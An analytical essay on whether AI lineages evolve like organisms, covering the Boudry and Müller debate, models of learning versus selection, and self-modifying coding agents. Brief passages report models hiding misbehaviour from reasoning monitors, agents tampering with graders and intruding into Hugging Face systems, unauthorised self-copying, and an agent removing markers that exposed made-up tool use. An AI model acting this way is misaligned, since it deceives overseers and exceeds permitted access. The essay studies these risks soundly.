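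Boudry accepts that training data helps explain why language models sometimes appear deceptive. The models learn from text by humans, who do have evolved drives, and a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will tend to continue the story. Boudry calls this only "the appearance of deception". When a moth's wing pattern fools a predator, the genes for that pattern leave more copies. In Boudry's view, a deployed language model's future copying does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

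That distinction helps explain where a behaviour came from, but is less useful for judging its danger. Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be "worrying enough" in a system that can imitate deceptive people. The distinction also describes training less well than deployment. Lo and Zhao cite a case from 2025 in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

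Lo and Zhao give a more serious example from an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026. Roughly 1,200 AI agents took part, and much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them joined in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face. The agents came from a line of at most a few dozen generations, all under human control. A low generation count therefore makes long blind selection among models an unlikely explanation for elaborate and harmful behaviour, but it is not evidence that AI systems lack such behaviour.

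Boudry and Friederich accept most of this. They say their argument does not rule out catastrophic deception by AI. They claim only that deception without a gradual build-up over generations would not be Darwinian. They also leave aside the argument that a capable system might protect itself because survival helps with almost any goal.

### The exchange between Boudry and the authors of Evolvable AI

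Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication will keep AI under control. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which had little to do with whether humans could control them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, evolvable AI will probably be selected for cognitive ability, which may erode control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program has almost no means of affecting the people who run it.

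They also disagree about how close current methods are to an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without human control. An existing example is Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves, compete for memory and processing time, and have evolved parasites. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, is getting closer to such a scenario. Boudry disagrees because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

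Open-weight models are a harder case, because many people decide which versions to keep and adapt. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to the history of crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred separately for their own purposes. Both descriptions may be right at different times, since a model is still domesticated when a hobbyist adapts it but not when it copies itself without anyone's approval.

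Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary in PNAS, and Müller and colleagues published their reply on 2 July 2026. They did not dispute that AI has had few generations, but argued that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because breeders will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their observable behaviour. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but points out that animal breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

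The reply also treats deception as a possible route to blind selection. Whether it evolved or came from training, deception could give AI systems influence over humans, and so let them reproduce with heritable variation. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited vulnerabilities in host computers to copy themselves without authorisation. This route would reverse the order in Boudry's account, in which dangerous drives come after a long period of evolution in the wild.

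Müller and colleagues concede that the self-copying observed so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They also agree that SARS-CoV-2 had evolved in an ecosystem scenario before it infected humans, while evolvable AI may still be at an early stage. They say their comparison with Wuhan was about prevention, since people knew how new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly.

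Boudry finds it plausible that self-replicating AI will eventually get loose, through an accident or a malicious release. He accepts that it would be hard to eliminate, because every failed attempt would favour the copies best at evading control, and he supports a ban on releasing such agents. But he expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, rather than the end of humanity. That comparison is only partly reassuring because, as he and Friederich point out, most computer viruses do not evolve on their own.

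A low generation count would offer much less protection once AI could reproduce without human control, because a self-copying program would not have to wait for developers to train its successor. If it reproduced once an hour, it would reach 3,000 generations in 125 days and a million in about 114 years. Selection could accumulate over those generations only if the copies differed in ways that their own copies inherited.

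## The case that one AI generation does the work of many biological ones

Comparing 17 AI generations with 3,000 generations of yeast makes sense only if a generation achieves about as much in each, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. In yeast, a useful mutation has to arise by chance, and then the mutant's descendants have to outgrow the rest. An AI developer can study what a model does badly, change the next one accordingly and keep what already worked. If one such step achieves as much as hundreds of yeast generations, 17 steps achieve more than 3,000 generations of yeast.

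### From artificial life to evolvable AI

This argument is older than modern AI. Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted in *Artificial Life* that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. Humans would design them at first, but they would then reproduce and evolve extremely fast.

The prediction rested on an idea from the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Lamarck was wrong about giraffes, but Farmer and Belin point out that human culture does work this way, because people teach each other what they have learned. Through culture, humans went from the emergence of language to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years. Farmer and Belin say this was so fast because people pass on acquired characteristics directly and innovate by conscious design instead of "random guessing".

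Artificial organisms would extend this process from ideas to bodies. In Farmer and Belin's version of the story, the giraffe realises that a longer neck would be useful and genetically engineers its offspring to have one. Farmer and Belin expected humans to do the engineering at first, much as car designers revise blueprints, and the organisms to take over as they became more intelligent.

Culture is better evidence for fast change per year than for fast change per generation. Fifty thousand years is about 2,000 human generations, and ideas also spread between people of the same age, so culture changes quickly partly because it can change within a generation.

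Hendrycks makes a different argument about speed in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, agreeing that the number of generations matters and absolute time does not, but expecting AI to have far more generations. In a scenario he calls speculative, AI systems modify their own code up to thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of generations pass within a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would mean one every two and a half seconds.

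Hendrycks also thinks such rapid change would not break the chain of inheritance, because each version needs to resemble only the one just before it, even if a year of small changes produces something very different. This may be true of a future in which AI rewrites itself, but the GPT line still has only 17 steps, and his argument is not evidence that each step achieved more than a biological generation.

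Müller, Steels and Szathmáry address that question more directly in *Evolvable AI*. Like Farmer and Belin, they argue that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming" in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper.

### Three ways to achieve more in a generation

A developer, or perhaps an AI system itself, can write what the system has learned into the form that its successors inherit, whereas an animal's learning is lost when it dies unless it has taught others. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues count several existing techniques as steps in this direction. Developers can pass on a model's weights, merge the weights of several models, or attach an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how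 a model behaves.

Pretraining involves a related kind of inheritance. *Instrumental succession* compares it to Lamarck's theory because the words and phrases that people use most often become embedded in the model. But the model inherits these from human culture, not from an earlier model. This gives every new model a large head start but does not by itself make each generation better than the last.

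AI can also benefit from *directed variation*, meaning new variants that come from learning or design instead of random mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that a language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Directed variation can still go wrong, as when an engineer's idea for an improvement fails, but such ideas are usually better than random copying errors.

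A lineage can save even more time by taking a whole working module from another lineage. Bacteria do this when they acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, which saves them the generations needed to evolve resistance themselves. Müller and colleagues also compare the process to cancer, which can reuse developmental programs already in its host's genome. Borrowing is therefore not unique to AI, but an AI system with internet access could search for the module it needs, whereas a bacterium can take only the genes it happens to encounter.

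### A model of adaptation after the environment changes

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao calculate how much difference learning and design could make. They count each cycle of improving a model or agent as a generation, and a cycle could be much shorter than the interval between releases.

Each individual chooses one of two actions, *a* or *b*. The environment then takes one of two states, and everyone faces the same one. In one state only the individuals that chose *a* reproduce, and in the other only those that chose *b*. A plant faces a similar problem if its seeds can sprout early or late and the weather kills one group or the other.

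Individuals inherit a probability *f* of choosing *a*. A lineage whose members always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* was the right choice, so a lineage does better if some members choose *a* and others choose *b*. If *a* succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when *f* equals *p*.

The environment then changes permanently. In Lo and Zhao's worked example, *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to an adapted lineage, which already has an *f* of 0.6, while all the others still have an *f* of 0.4.

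Lo and Zhao measure how badly the population fits its new environment by its *growth regret*, the growth it loses per generation by not behaving in the best way:

growth regret = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

For a mixed population, *f* is the average across all individuals. If *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the population grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*, so halving the gap cuts the regret to about a quarter.

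Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to recover. The rate in the table is the long-run rate at which regret declines exponentially.

| Mechanism | How the population improves | Rate | Rate in the example | Average fall in regret per generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | The adapted lineage outgrows the other | 2Δ | 0.162 | 15% |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit the improvement | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 19% |
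| Agent-directed | Agents also create variants and keep the best | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ) | 0.824 | 56% |

In the Darwinian case, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the lineages' shares of the population change. Δ, the adapted lineage's growth advantage per generation, is 0.081 here, the same as the other lineage's regret. The rate is twice Δ because regret depends on the square of the gap.

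In the Lamarckian case, λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that the other lineage closes in each generation by learning and passing on what it has learned. Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.1, so *f* rises from 0.4 to 0.42, then to 0.438, and gradually approaches 0.6. Selection continues, but it weakens as the two lineages become more alike, so the long-run rate doesn't depend on Δ.

In the agent-directed case, an agent creates *n* variants of itself before it learns. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. An outside evaluator identifies the variant closest to the optimum, and the agent keeps that one. Gₙ(ρ) measures how much this search adds and equals the average value of −ln(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. With one variant and a ρ of 0.5, Gₙ(ρ) is 0.307, and search and learning together shrink the gap by about a third per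 generation.

Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations to find how many generations each mechanism needs on average.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 130 | 15 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Each additional variant helps, but by less than the one before. If each variant can close at most half the gap, even an unlimited number could not cut regret to 1% in fewer than three generations. If a variant can close the whole gap (a ρ of 1), the gain has no upper limit, but it still grows slowly. Gₙ(1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is 2.9 for ten variants and 9.8 for 10,000, the number of agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

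Variants also cost money. Suppose λ is 0.1 and each variant costs 5% as much as a generation's learning. To adapt as cheaply as possible, an agent should create nine variants per generation if ρ is 1, five if it is 0.5 and three if it is 0.2. If ρ is 0.005, it should not search at all. Such an agent therefore searches less when the problem is harder.

### Why a rare good variant delays only Darwinian evolution

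The adapted lineage is a minority for most of the 145 Darwinian generations. With a growth advantage of 0.081, the lineage takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 individuals to half the population. Until then, most individuals behave as they did before the change.

Lo and Zhao call this delay the *seed penalty*. Each time the adapted lineage starts ten times rarer, Darwinian evolution needs about 28 more generations. If nobody starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

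With inherited learning, the other 9,999 individuals in every 10,000 can improve without waiting for the adapted lineage to replace them. They would reach the optimum even if that lineage did not exist. The same is true when agents search for better variants.

The seed penalty accounts for most of the difference between 145 generations and 22. Once the adapted lineage is common, the mechanisms are much closer in speed. Cutting regret from 1% to 0.1% takes another 15 generations in the Darwinian case, 11 in the Lamarckian case and 2.8 in the agent-directed case with one variant. So in the long run, inherited learning is only 1.3 times as fast as selection alone, and agent-directed evolution is about five times as fast.

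So one AI generation does not do the work of a fixed number of biological ones. One agent-directed generation with a single variant does the work of about 37 Darwinian generations if the goal is to cut regret to 10%, about 23 if it is 1% and about 18 if it is 0.1%. At 23 to one, the GPT line's 17 steps would match about 400 Darwinian generations, still well short of 3,000. Other parameter values would give a different figure, and Lo and Zhao did not choose theirs to match any real AI system.

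Learning also has to be fairly effective to help. Lamarckian evolution has the higher long-run rate only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), or about 0.078 in the example. When Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.01, the population took 223 generations to cut its regret to 1%, compared with 145 without learning. Slow learning made the poorly adapted lineage slightly better, which weakened the selection against it.

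### What the model leaves out

Lo and Zhao assume that every variant is an improvement. Chance affects how far a variant moves towards the optimum, but not its direction. The agent does not need to know where the optimum is, because the evaluator already contains that information. Much of the difficulty in real engineering is finding out which changes help, but the model supplies that information to its agents.

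The model also has only one trait, whereas an AI system has many. A change that improves one trait can affect others, as when OpenAI's training for a "Nerdy" personality spread a habit of mentioning goblins. Agents with many traits would have to find changes whose benefits outweighed their side effects.

The population in the model only has to change how often it chooses each of two actions it could already perform. Lo and Zhao's result therefore shows how learning can speed up adjustment, but it gives no estimate of how many AI generations it would take to build a complex adaptation such as an eye.

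It also doesn't cover new levels of organisation. Individuals reproduce separately throughout, and no group of them can start reproducing as a unit. An agent could reach the best value of *f* in six generations and be no closer to a major transition. Open Forum is similarly cautious about AI trends that resemble past transitions, such as growing complexity and agents that work in teams, noting that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

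Some of the simplifications make AI look slower than it could be. λ, ρ and *n* stay the same in every generation, but a system that became better at improving itself might speed up. Lo and Zhao also favour Darwinian evolution by assuming that the right behaviour already exists when the environment changes. If the population had to wait for a mutation to produce that behaviour, 145 generations would not be enough.

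### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then consider a mistaken evaluator, so that search and learning lead towards the wrong target while reproduction still depends on the real environment. Measured against that target, the agent improves exactly as fast as before, but its true regret levels off at a value that depends on how far the target is from the optimum. Creating more variants makes the regret reach that value sooner but does not lower it.

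Even a small error in the evaluator's target can keep the agent from reaching the optimum. If the optimum is 0.6 and the target is 0.55, the agent eliminates about 94% of its initial regret within several generations, then stops improving. If the target is 0.3, the agent ends up with more than twice its initial regret, even though its measured performance improves throughout.

Natural selection can eventually correct the population, because the adapted lineage still has the best behaviour and keeps outgrowing the other. But the smaller the evaluator's error, the smaller this lineage's advantage and the longer the correction takes. With a target of 0.55, the growth advantage is about 0.005, and the adapted lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Directed search can therefore make most of the progress in a few generations and leave the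 rest to natural selection, which needs thousands.

The correction also requires that the adapted lineage exist. In AI, that lineage might be a rival developer's models, trained against better tests. If every developer relied on the same flawed test, there would be no better models for selection to favour.

Evaluators do make such mistakes. Lo and Zhao mention an experiment with self-modifying agents in which one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed made-up tool use.

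### Whether designed changes beat random mutations

The speedup that real AI development gets from directed variation depends on how often designed changes help. For mutations, biologists describe this with a *distribution of fitness effects*, which gives the proportions of mutations that are harmful, neutral or beneficial, and the size of their effects.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, made a similar distribution for AI from *ablation experiments*, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system, keep the rest the same and measure the effect on performance. Of the 935 experiments Spiro collected from 161 publications, 568 involved removing a whole component. The removal made performance worse in 68% of these, made little difference in 19% and improved it in 13%.

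In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher figure for AI to directed search, since researchers try changes they think might help. Taken at face value, these figures would make a change to an AI design 2 to 13 times as likely to help as a random mutation.

But removing parts is a weak test of this. Researchers usually run these ablations on a finished system to show that each part contributes, and they often expect performance to get worse. Spiro compares the removals to experiments in which biologists disable a gene. Such experiments show how much a working system depends on its existing parts, while directed variation involves adding or redesigning parts. A better test would look at every change developers tried in hope of improvement, including the many unpublished failures.

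The 13% figure is also uncertain. None of the 140 experiments Spiro collected by hand showed an improvement, but 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers did. Spiro attributes this difference to the hand-collected experiments only removing components, while the others included substitutions that could improve performance. But substitutions don't explain the 13% figure, which comes from removals alone. If all the hand-collected experiments are among the 568 removals, about 17% of the remaining removals must have improved performance.

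Extraction errors could account for some of this difference. For example, lower error rates are better, so a language model that treated every higher score as better would record some harmful changes as improvements. Spiro acknowledges that published studies may over-represent successful designs. On the biological side, data on individual mutations were available for only two of the organisms, so Spiro generated artificial samples for the rest from published summaries.

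Even if 13% is roughly right, it is far below the 100% implied by Lo and Zhao's assumption that every variant helps. If only 13% of variants help, and the agent keeps its current behaviour when a variant doesn't, cutting regret to 1% with one variant per generation would take about 17 generations instead of 6.2. With ten variants per generation, it would take about 7, provided that the evaluator can still tell which variants help.

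## The case for counting steps inside training instead of model releases

A released model is the result of a long search during training, so some writers look for the equivalent of evolution in that search. If each adjustment of the weights used 60 million tokens, DeepSeek adjusted V3's weights about 250,000 times while training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 80 times the 3,000 generations in which laboratory yeast evolved large clusters. Training four such models would take about a million adjustments in total.

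In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that training corresponds to evolution rather than to human learning. Training compresses a vast amount of text into weights, much as evolution slowly compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA. Human learning corresponds to what happens after training, when the finished model picks up a new task from the instructions and examples it is given while its weights stay fixed. Buckman admits that the analogy is imperfect, because language models hold more numbers than human DNA does and are far more capable at "birth" than a baby.

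Besides adjustments, one could count the trial runs that a developer makes before the main one, though the developer discards most of them. One could also count the rounds of an automated search for better agents, of which there can be many.

### How gradient descent resembles selection

Developers adjust weights by *gradient descent*. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model did on a batch of examples, such as how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. The *gradient* gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with a new batch:

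new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves *w* to 0.6 and cuts the loss to 5.76.

Mutation and selection can also follow a gradient, without anyone calculating it. In a simple model, an organism's genome is a list of numbers. The organism splits into an exact copy and a mutant, in which every number has shifted by a tiny random amount, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. Mutations that raise fitness therefore survive more often than those that lower it, while shifts that don't affect fitness are equally likely in opposite directions and cancel out on average. As a result, the average surviving mutation points along the gradient, the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

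Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a version of this for neural networks. They add a random number with standard deviation σ to every weight and always accept the mutant if its loss is no higher. If its loss is higher by ΔU, they accept it with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is. For small mutations, the result is

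average change per mutation = −(βσ²/2) × gradient

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. In the one-weight example, σ = 0.01 and β = 1 give a learning rate of 0.00005, so matching the progress of one ordinary gradient step takes more than 2,000 proposed mutations on average.

The advantage of gradient updates over random mutation grows with the size of the network. If the search accepts only mutants whose loss is no higher, a typical mutation to a network with a billion weights is about 80,000 times as long as the average progress it brings, because almost all of the movement is in directions that barely change the loss. Calculating the gradient avoids this waste, so if weight updates count as evolution, 250,000 of them could achieve far more than 250,000 rounds of mutation and selection.

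### Where the resemblance breaks down

The equivalence assumes that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and that the standard of fitness stays fixed. Real evolution doesn't meet these assumptions, because DNA changes in discrete steps, some mutations are more common than others, and an organism's fitness depends on rivals that are evolving too. With sexual reproduction, the average change in a population still follows the gradient if mutations are so small that none affects the value of another.

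The noise also differs, because in ordinary training it comes from the choice of examples in each batch. If every example that raises one weight also raises another, the two weights will always move together, whereas random mutations shift them independently.

A more serious objection is that selection needs a population. The process that Whitelam and colleagues analyse has only one network at a time, which a mutant may replace. They point out that gradient descent needs no population, which makes their result more general mathematically but less useful for counting generations, because if a single network can follow the gradient, following it is not evidence of evolution in a population.

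Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, comes closer to biology by starting with a population of asexual organisms. In each generation, their average genotype changes as follows:

change in average genotype = genetic variance × slope of fitness

Grimmer proves that one can divide such a population into lineages and track each with a form of gradient descent if the simulation adds random drift. The variance of the drift must equal the variance of new mutations minus any increase in the lineage's own variance. Ordinary training doesn't add this drift. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, also needs a change to its *momentum*, the part of each step that carries over from earlier steps.

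Even with those corrections, one training run would simulate only one lineage. To simulate the whole population, a researcher would have to run many lineages and weight each by its accumulated fitness. A normal training run is therefore not a faithful simulation of evolution, though gradient descent can be part of one.

The resemblance is also very broad. The evolutionary biologist Frank describes natural selection, gradient descent and Adam with a single equation, which has terms for the force that drives improvement, the scale of movement, bias and noise. But the same equation also covers Newton's method, which mathematicians long worked by hand, so sharing this form with natural selection is not enough to make something evolve.

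### What animals lose when they die

Training may be closer to what an animal learns during its life than to evolution. According to Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, animals perform billions of learning steps in each generation and lose that learning when they die, while selection changes the genome only slightly. At a conservative two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step.

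Pope estimates that even if human culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate assumes that a brain update adds as much information as an evolutionary update, and Pope thinks it probably adds more.

Pope disputes the *sharp left turn*, a predicted sudden leap in AI capabilities like the one humans made. In Pope's view, humans leapt ahead because culture preserved learning that had previously been lost, and AI development has no comparable loss to prevent. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of short-lived learners.

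AI developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like the same waste. Pope replies that each leading model uses much more computing power than the last, so the earlier training is a small part of the total. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training perfectly would save little. If each model used only twice as much as the last, the earlier models together would have used as much as the newest, but even that is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

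In this comparison, a weight update corresponds to a brain update, and all 250,000 updates belong to one lifetime. Pope still thinks progress could accelerate if AI contributes to AI research or gathers its own training data. Both would let one model's work improve the next, much as culture lets one human generation build on the work of another.

### Engineers in the place of evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also compares training to learning rather than to evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which Byrnes wrote when GPT-3 was the newest GPT model, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Byrnes says the analogy with evolution has three ingredients: an automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm, the outer process does most of the design, and the inner algorithm is intelligent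 by itself once the search ends. Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of the three.

Byrnes prefers an analogy in which engineers take evolution's place, and it differs from Buckman's at every level.

| In biology | Buckman's equivalent | Byrnes's equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution | Gradient descent | Engineers writing code |
| Genome | Trained weights | The code for training and running the model |
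| Learning during life | Learning from the prompt, with fixed weights | Gradient descent |

Byrnes argues that automated search works best for algorithms that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as those that recognise images. It is less suited to learning algorithms, which can take weeks to run on a large computer cluster and rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out.

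Developers searching for a learning algorithm the way evolution did would have to train each candidate for weeks or months before judging it. The search would yield only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune an algorithm designed by humans but not to invent a new one. The developers would also be unlikely to wait years for the search to finish. They would look at what went wrong and fix it themselves.

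This argument depends partly on whether evolution designed specific abilities or mostly a way of learning them. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and Byrnes thinks almost all of a person's knowledge comes from learning. CuriousApe11 asked about the comparison in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), and Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He added that others, such as the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, consider learning less important. If these psychologists are right, training looks more like evolution, because it also builds specific abilities into what it produces.

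Byrnes also allows that the analogy with evolution could hold if training produced a model that starts with broad knowledge and can keep extending it without further training. Byrnes thought this unlikely and saw only part of it in GPT-3. Agents that can work for days on an unsolved problem come closer, so this part of Byrnes's argument has weakened since. But even if training as a whole resembles evolution, each weight update isn't necessarily a round of reproduction.

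Trial runs have a better claim to be counted as generations. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power. When a developer tests several training recipes on small models, keeps the best and varies it again before the final run, each round of recipes is a generation shaped by human selection. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these generations there have been, and trials run side by side belong to the same generation.

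### Agents that rewrite their own code

Automated search can produce generations in a more literal sense. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system of self-modifying coding agents that Boudry and Müller's group disagreed about. Each agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the code that gives the model its tools, instructions and way of working. The language model stays fixed while the scaffold evolves.

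The search starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its working descendants. In each round, the system chooses a parent from the archive. Another language model proposes an improvement based on the record of a task the parent failed, and the parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it passes. A new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

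The chance of becoming a parent depends on the share of tasks an agent solves, α, and on how many working children it already has, *n*:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, about twice that of the weaker, still childless agent. Good agents therefore reproduce more often, but the search doesn't concentrate on one family.

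Zhang and colleagues ran the process for 80 rounds, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes to the agents included a tool for editing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

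The archive mattered a great deal, since the SWE-bench score reached only 23% when each new agent had to descend from the latest working one. Always choosing the highest scorer as the parent gave 39.7%. The best agent's lineage twice included a child that did worse than its parent, which a stricter search would have discarded. Self-modification also helped, as the score reached only 39% when the original agent wrote all the changes.

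The eighty rounds produced fewer than eighty generations, however. Only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench, or about 41, could still edit code. Many of those were siblings or cousins, so the longest lineage must have been shorter than 41 generations.

Later systems have changed how the search chooses parents and modifies agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) lists among the successors, rates a potential parent by its descendants' performance as well as its own. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that has failed a task studies how an agent from a different lineage approached it, then adapts what it has learned to its own code.

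Liu and colleagues raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% with only 24 new agents and 200 task evaluations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% under the same limits. Their own system reached 74.6% when lineages could not borrow from each other. It improved less on 60 SWE-bench tasks, from 68.3% to 78.3%. Liu and colleagues caution that luck could account for part of the difference between methods because they ran few independent searches.

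Automated search has not yet needed many more generations than there have been model releases. The Polyglot search had at most 24, compared with 17 steps between GPT version numbers, but it took only about 40 hours. If each new agent descended from the last and took the same time to produce, 3,000 generations would take about seven months. But the extra generations might achieve little on a test that the agents had almost finished after 24.

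One way to keep selection going is to let the test evolve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolve coding agents alongside agents that review their work. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. On DeepSWE, a harder programming benchmark, the best coding agent solved 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator was fixed.

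The same method can correct a biased evaluator. In a search for agents that write scientific papers, a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, and the search produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates. As in nature, the standard of success changes as others evolve. But humans still supply the fixed examples and the rules for replacing reviewers, so this is still a breeder scenario.

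### Which steps are generations

A step inside training or search counts as a generation only if something reproduces, its offspring inherit from it, and variants compete to leave offspring.

| Step | Reproduction | Inheritance | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight update | None; one set of weights changes | Almost everything carries over | None |
| Trial training run | A developer reuses the recipe with changes | Recipe | For a place in later runs |
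| New agent in a Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent modifies a copy of its code | Scaffold | To become a parent |

Weight updates only optimise the model. An ordinary training run has no rival versions of the model, so none can leave more offspring than another. Some training methods do keep a population of networks and copy the better ones, and each round of copying would be a generation.

Weight updates still matter to the argument about complex traits because gradient descent, like cumulative selection, builds on what earlier steps kept, so it can produce complex behaviour within one training run. But it favours whatever lowers the loss, which is not necessarily what would help a model survive or copy itself. Training would produce self-preservation or deception only if they improved performance in training or came with something else that did.

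A major transition starts with entities that reproduce separately. Optimisation is not enough for one, because a weight update involves no reproduction. Agents in a Darwin Gödel Machine do reproduce separately, but they depend on the search program to choose parents and create offspring.

### What survives a new training run

The count of weight updates restarts at zero when a developer trains a new model from random weights, even if the model inherits recipes and outputs from earlier ones. But when DeepSeek made V3.1 by continuing to train V3, the new model kept the results of V3's roughly 250,000 updates and, at the same batch size, added about 14,000 more.

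A scaffold can remain useful after the language model it evolved with is replaced. Zhang and colleagues switched the best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it had evolved with, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the new model, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. Liu and colleagues moved a scaffold from a Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 45% to 75%. A lineage of scaffolds could therefore continue through several generations of models, even if each model was trained from scratch.

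The inherited scaffold does not always help much. When Zhang and colleagues moved the best Polyglot agent from OpenAI's o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 36.8% of tasks, compared with 35.6% for the original, unevolved scaffold.

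## How much selection one generation can deliver

A generation of AI can be worth more or less than a generation of yeast. Much depends on how strict the selection of parents is and how much of the parents' advantage reaches their offspring. Animal and plant breeders combine these two in the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

The *selection differential*, S, is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population's average. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on to offspring. The *response*, R, is how far the next generation's average moves.

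*The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* estimates that milk yield in the first lactation of Korean Holstein cows has a heritability of 0.28. If the chosen parents are 1,000 kilograms a year above the herd's average, their daughters should be about 280 kilograms above it. The other 720 kilograms came from feed, health, luck and other things the daughters do not inherit. (Bulls give no milk, so breeders estimate their merit from female relatives.)

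The same arithmetic applies when an AI developer tests many training recipes on small models and keeps the best. Suppose the winner scores 10 points above the average, and 40% of the variation in scores comes from the recipes, with the rest coming from random starting weights and the order of the data. A new model trained with the winning recipe should then score about 4 points above the average.

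The breeder's equation measures change per generation. To get change per year, breeders divide by the generation time, which they call the generation interval, L, and measure by the parents' age:

response per year = h²S / L

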